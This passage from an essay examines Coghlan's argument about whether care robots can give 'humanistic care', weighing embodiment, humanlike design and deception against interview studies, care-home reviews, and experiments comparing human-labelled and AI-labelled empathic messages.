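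Andtfolk and Estman describe robots as executing programmed functions within predefined parameters. This is a poor description of machines that run on language models, since no designer writes their replies in advance. But their point about responsibility does not depend on that description. If the android fails to come on the worst night of a patient's illness, she can complain to the hospital or the manufacturer, but it would make little sense to reproach the android. Meacham and Studley noticed this difficulty and proposed dropping responsibility as a requirement, because they think a reasonable expectation of continued care fills the same ethical role. It fills only part of that role, since we can also reasonably expect a lift or an alarm clock to keep working. Coghlan mentions responsibility when he discusses care ethics but does not include it in his definition of humanistic care.

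Andtfolk and Estman also warn against changing the meaning of "caring" to fit what machines can do. Coghlan largely avoids this by saying that his second sense derives from the first, but a company selling "humanistic care robots" might not explain the distinction to its customers.

### If robots became conscious

Coghlan assumes that robots will lack consciousness for the foreseeable future. He says this is widely accepted and does not argue for it. His main conclusion depends on this assumption less than one might expect, because a conscious android might still lack a human kind of understanding, as a dog does. If engineers could copy and repair the android indefinitely, it might have feelings without facing anything much like death.

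However, consciousness would affect the expressivist account, because Coghlan designed it for machines that express feelings without having any. A conscious android might be bored or frightened while it held a patient's hand, so its tenderness could be insincere in a way that an unfeeling machine's cannot.

Trying to build such a carer also raises a moral problem. Wachsmuth reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that we should not create self-conscious robots without good reason, because they would very probably suffer. Wachsmuth considers the reply that robots able to suffer might be more empathetic carers, but sets it aside because no such robots exist. If Coghlan is right about what full humanistic care requires, engineers could move towards it only by giving robots something like human vulnerability, which is what worries Metzinger.

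### Whether the carer needs a body

Coghlan distinguishes robots from on-screen avatars because robots have bodies and can interact with us physically. He was writing in 2021, before chatbots that produce fluent words of comfort were widely used. His account of human carers makes it difficult to exclude these chatbots. He says people can convey humanistic care through words and tone of voice, and a friend who telephones a dying man from another country can surely give it. A machine's voice, or even its written messages, could then meet his conditions if people recognised human compassion in them and took comfort for that reason.

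A body would still add a great deal. A hand to hold may comfort someone too ill or confused to follow a conversation. Touch can also be more honest than words. An embrace can evoke human solidarity without stating anything, whereas a chatbot that tells a widow it has lost someone too is saying something false. Designers can prevent such statements, but the machine may then have less to say that sounds like fellowship.

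The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar discusses the companion chatbot Replika in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, a collection edited by Loh and Loh (2023). She denies that people can have a relationship with it comparable to one between humans, but she does not think the lack of mutual feeling alone rules out every affective relationship. Her view is similar to Coghlan's, and it concerns a machine with no body. Coghlan has since left open whether people may come to attribute real feelings to advanced chatbots, which lack the mechanical look that reminds people what a robot is.

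### How humanlike should the robot be?

Coghlan recommends making robots that have bodies more humanlike, because he thinks vividly humanlike hands, faces, postures and voices may express humanistic care better than cartoonish, animal-like or obviously mechanical ones. He would also like roboticists to work with artists, dramatists and novelists, who know how a gesture or a phrase can move people.

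Coghlan admits that such robots may seem creepy or laughable. The roboticist Masahiro Mori gave the name "uncanny valley" to the unease people feel when a robot looks almost human but not quite. Loh and Loh cite the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who concludes that a robot should not be too similar to a human if it is to elicit empathy. She is concerned with empathy for the robot, while Coghlan needs the patient to find something like empathy in it. Her point still matters for his argument, because a patient who recoils from the android's face is unlikely to find any.

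A robot may not need to be as realistic as Coghlan recommends. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of triangles and a circle moving around, and most viewers naturally described the shapes as angry or afraid. Sympathetic understanding is harder to convey than anger, but a good puppeteer can make a wooden figure look compassionate. Coghlan has a better case for saying that *some* human likeness is necessary than for recommending a great deal of it.

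More realism would also weaken his answer to Sparrow. The patient has to recognise human compassion in the android while remembering that it is a machine. More lifelike skin, voice and timing may make that harder to remember, especially for someone who is frightened or has dementia.

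## What older people, experiments and care homes show

Coghlan left it to later research to find out how well a humanistic robot could console people and which designs would work best. The evidence so far concerns simpler machines, and much of it comes from people who had seen them only on video.

### Three robots on video

For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021), Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 people aged 65 and over who lived alone in an Australian city. Twelve were women, and all 16 managed with little help, such as a weekly cleaner. The researchers visited them at home, asked what sort of human company they liked, and then showed them three videos of about a minute each. The first was of ElliQ, a talking home assistant with a moving head that lights up. It suggests walks and video calls and reminds people to take their medication. The second was of Vector,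 a small toylike vehicle on tank treads, and the third was of Biscuit, a furry robot dog that moves its ears and wags its tail when stroked.

People's opinions of ElliQ depended partly on how much human company they wanted. Beth (the names are pseudonyms) was very lonely, and often sat in her wheelchair in the front yard hoping a passer-by would chat. She thought ElliQ's talk would be comforting in a silent house. Gwen, a lifelong loner, disliked the idea of something so like another person in the home. Others found ElliQ rude, or complained that it talked all the time.

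Many participants preferred Biscuit, and some called the two talking robots cold. Louise said, "There's more compassion with the dog than the first two", and added that the other two didn't give a damn. Sarah said you could stroke Biscuit and look into its eyes, and she thought you got some sort of empathy back from the way it tilted its head.

This is awkward for Coghlan, who thinks a robot may express humanistic care better if it resembles a human rather than an animal. He could reply that Louise was talking about a dog's affection, which differs from a fellow mortal's understanding. That is probably right, but it suggests that some lonely people may want affection more than humanistic care.

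The study did not directly test whether humanlike robots express care better, because it did not include an android. ElliQ is humanlike only in its speech, and it mostly offers reminders and suggestions rather than consolation. Sarah liked things about Biscuit such as its eyes and the tilt of its head, which are bodily expressions of the kind Coghlan thinks important. The videos also differed. The ElliQ and Vector videos resembled advertisements, while Biscuit's was a favourable BBC news story in which care home residents stroked the dog and smiled. Everyone saw Biscuit last, so Coghlan and colleagues suspect that some of the praise for it was a reaction against ElliQ.

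Participants also cared a lot about control. Lisa called ElliQ's reminders nagging, and Brianne said she might want to take an axe to it. Jerry and several others feared that a machine that did things for them would make them lazy or dull their minds. Carmen imagined a visitor finding her talking to a robot and deciding it was time for her to move out of her home. Biscuit seemed much less threatening. Brianne liked the thought of picking it up and being in charge, and Calvin liked being able to turn it on only when he wanted company. No human carer could offer that much control, and a robot might lose some of this appeal if it seemed to understand its owner as an equal.

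The angriest objections were about dignity. Several people found Vector patronising because it looked like a child's toy. Stephanie was furious at the suggestion that older people would want a machine for a companion, which she took as an insult to her whole age group. Gwen had always hated putting on a front with other people, and thought talking to Biscuit would mean pretending again.

None of the 16 objected that the robots would deceive them, and one said deception was unlikely in people without dementia. This supports Coghlan's claim that someone can respond to a robot without being wrong about what it is. Other researchers had suggested that robot pets can be satisfying if people knowingly give in to the fiction, but Coghlan and colleagues answer that some older people would regard giving in as itself false. This reveals a weakness in the comparison with fiction, since a patient may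 refuse an android's embrace precisely because they understand that the android feels nothing.

### Coldness and shame

Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, used interviews with 67 people in German-speaking Switzerland (27 older people, 23 professional carers and 17 family carers). The interviewers asked about Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, about 1.2 metres tall, that talks, gestures and has software for recognising emotions. Pepper looks far more human than ElliQ, yet people called it cold too. One professional carer said that responding to someone and validating their feelings creates a relationship, and that a machine could never build one.

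Some of the same interviews contain a point in favour of robots. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of different carers, because she was uncomfortable with so many people seeing her in such a vulnerable state. A relative said that even men with advanced dementia can still feel ashamed of being washed by women. The shame these people described was real, but they were imagining a more capable machine than Pepper, which cannot bathe anybody.

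Mihailov and Wangmo argue that critics of care robots often confuse reduced human contact with emotional neglect. The critics have good evidence that isolation harms people, but this doesn't show that reducing contact harms people who still have enough of it. Humans can empathize, but they also tend to judge others by how they look and smell, and to lose patience when a person with dementia keeps asking the same question.

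Coghlan describes a different benefit. His patient is comforted by recognising human understanding in her carer, whereas the woman who dreads the bath wants no one there who can understand what is happening. The two benefits may even require opposite designs. Mihailov and Wangmo cite an experiment in which people told a faceless avatar more about a personal event than others told a humanlike one. If the same is true of robots, a face that lets an android express sympathy could also make a naked patient feel watched.

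Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, reported on 116 interviews. Sixty-seven were with German speakers, apparently the same group as before, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The other 49 were with French speakers, whose views were similar. Almost everyone thought that care depends on relationships between people, and feared that robots would replace human carers. Many would accept Pepper for practical jobs such as fetching a glass of water, and some described it as a second-best option if there were too few staff. One professional carer, asked about receiving a Pepper as a gift, would have preferred to tell the family to visit more often.

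Many of the older participants, whose average age was 87, thought they were too old for such a machine, or their carers thought so. Some of this resistance may fade. One older participant refused a stairlift at first and later wished they had accepted it much earlier. The interviews also took place between September 2021 and June 2023, when few people of that age had probably talked to a fluent chatbot.

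### Humanoid robots in residential care

People's guesses about a robot can differ from their experience of living with one. In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 on humanoid robots in residential homes. They left out robot pets and chose studies that reported the experiences of both residents and carers. They organised the findings around Tronto's four elements of good care, the framework Hewitt also used.

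The robots did worst at attentiveness. When one resident said he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, the robot's reply dismissed this. When another resident began to talk about traumatic memories that a song had brought back, the robot kept playing music that made her sad. Some residents blamed themselves when a robot misunderstood them. Carers often had to step in. For example, one noticed that a robot's wrong answers were confusing people and switched it to playing music.

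The robots also made work for staff, who had to push one heavy machine long distances between rooms. Some staff compared another robot to an extra patient with dementia. A robot that accompanied walking groups kept to a fixed route and speed, whereas carers normally adjusted both to suit how the residents were that day. Some staff asked why their employers had bought expensive robots instead of raising wages.

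Robots also brought benefits. They often lifted the mood in a room and gave people something to talk about, and one that monitored safety at night left staff less tired. A man in one study valued a robot that greeted him by name every day, because no one else at the care centre responded to him that way.

That example sounds close to what Coghlan has in mind, but a person was remotely controlling the robot's side of the conversation. With a robot called Zora, carers had to type what it said. Some of the warmth that residents found in these robots may therefore have come from the people operating them. These cases show that people can take comfort from words delivered by a robot, but they are weak evidence about what an autonomous robot can express.

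Many of the failures were due to poor speech recognition and scripted replies, and robots that run on current language models should do better. But better conversation would not help with pushing the robot down a corridor. Yuan and colleagues propose four principles. Designers should consider the needs of carers as well as residents, weigh a robot's costs against its benefits, decide which tasks suit a robot and which suit a person, and keep improving the robot after a home starts using it. The second principle may sometimes count against having a robot at all, since a CD player can also play music.

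### Comforting messages with a human or an AI label

Psychologists have tested how much it matters who comforts us by keeping the words the same and changing what people believe about their source. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote empathic replies to emotional situations from the participants' own lives, and the researchers labelled each reply as human or AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most when a reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped to write a "human" reply also thought less of it.

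These results support Coghlan's view that people value something in human care besides the words and gestures. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* suggests that this might be the carer's capacity to be affected in return, because it describes a machine as a participant without that capacity. The results also partly support Sparrow's view, because some of the comfort that people took from the "human" replies depended on a false belief. But the results do not show that replies labelled as AI gave no comfort.

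Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, told participants truthfully whether a human or an AI had written each reply. In their first study, 152 adults imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read a reply from that source. Research assistants wrote the human replies and ChatGPT wrote the AI ones. A later study used better replies, some by trained crisis responders, and the last study used participants' own experiences.

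Across the four studies, people usually chose the human reply. When they chose AI, though, they rated its replies more highly and felt more heard. This is good evidence for Coghlan's answer to the deception objection, since these people knew a machine had written the replies. But people rated AI replies only when they had chosen them, so those most averse to AI rated few of them. Two of the studies also used students with an average age of about 19, who may respond quite differently from a frightened patient of 85.

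Coghlan also requires that other people can recognise what a robot expresses, so onlookers' opinions are relevant. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to judge replies to somebody else's experiences. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than those of crisis responders, even when they knew which were which, so it is not unusual for people to find compassion in a machine's words.

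All of these experiments used text, so they did not test what a robot's hand or face would add. They also leave unclear why the replies helped. Someone may feel better because she recognises human compassion in a message, as Coghlan's definition requires, or because the message describes her problem clearly. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people still prefer human comfort when they have to wait for it, though on a ward at night the wait may be too long.

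### Abi and Viv

Some Australian care homes already use Abi, a humanoid companion robot that winks and speaks gently. The young engineer Grace Brown runs Andromeda, the company that makes it. John Austin describes Abi sceptically in *Are robots the future of aged care?*, an article for National Seniors Australia, which campaigns for older people. The head of one aged care company says residents' moods have improved and staff bounce with excitement on the days Abi is there. But his praise comes from Brown's own website, and it is a customer's impression rather than a measurement. The excitement may also be partly due to novelty if Abi is there only on certain days.

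Austin would rather have a puppy than a robot. He also points out that wages are care companies' largest expense, so they have a financial reason to favor a machine that "enhances" their staff's capacity.

Viv is an AI companion that researchers designed with people living with dementia. Suraj Samtani, a clinical psychologist who worked on the project, described a pilot with twelve residents of a care home in southwest Sydney in an article for UNSW, his university. The residents' reported loneliness fell by 16% over five weeks. Samtani does not say whether Viv has a body, so the result may not concern a robot. He also mentions no control group, and residents may have felt less lonely partly because researchers were taking an interest in them. With only twelve people, a few large changes could account for much of the average fall. Samtani calls the pilot small and wants a larger randomised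 trial.

The most interesting evidence from the pilot is his account of a resident he calls Rose, who has dementia and often talks about her traumatic childhood and the loss of her mother. Staff in aged care typically have about 30 minutes a day for each resident, and they could not always sit with her. Viv let her repeat her story as often as she liked, and prompted her to name her feelings and recall happier times. Some of their conversations lasted two hours. Mihailov and Wangmo had recommended robots for this kind of patient listening.

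Residents called Viv a "lovely lady" and "a nice person to talk to". They may have been speaking loosely, as people do about television characters. But at least one had dementia, and some may really have believed that Viv was a woman who cared about them. Several others said clearly that they preferred talking to real people.

### Using such robots in eldercare

Coghlan does not say whether anyone should build or use humanistic care robots. He notes that both critics and supporters could use his conclusion that such robots would have to be very humanlike. Critics might say that these robots would speed up the replacement of human carers, or that the idea is repellent. Supporters might say that they would help vulnerable people and relieve an overwhelmed workforce. He adds that his argument does not imply that this kind of robot care is as important as functional care.

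Some practical conclusions follow from Coghlan's argument, although he does not draw them. If only people can give humanistic care in full, a robot that replaces a willing human carer deprives the patient of something, even if she is content, whereas a robot that sits with her when she would otherwise be alone does not. This favours using robots to supplement human care, or where no carer can come, as in the isolation wards that Coghlan describes.

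Carers may be unavailable because of an epidemic or because of budget cuts. A manager who cuts the night shift can then truthfully say that the robot is better than nothing. To prevent this, a home could set its staffing levels first and count the robot as an extra. The savings may be smaller than managers expect anyway, since Yuan and colleagues found that robots often needed additional staff, and Mihailov and Wangmo cite research from Japan in which robots increased the need for human labour. More capable robots could change that, which would make it more tempting to replace people.

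Coghlan's answer to the charge of deception covers only people who know what the robot is, so staff should tell them plainly that it feels nothing, and its makers should not let it claim otherwise. The experiment by Rubin and colleagues suggests that people will find the robot somewhat less comforting if they are told this, which gives companies a reason to be vague. People with dementia may forget the explanation, and hearing it again every day could upset them. Families and carers would have to judge whether the comfort the robot gives is worth the confusion.

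The interviews also strongly support letting each person choose. Beth wanted a talking machine in her quiet house and Gwen did not, and the woman who dreaded her bath might welcome a robot for bathing but for nothing else. Wangmo and colleagues warn that choice may be limited in institutions where robots have become part of the routine. A resident can freely refuse a robot only if staff will still come to her. Even then, Stephanie would still object, because she thought that offering such companions to older people insulted all of them.
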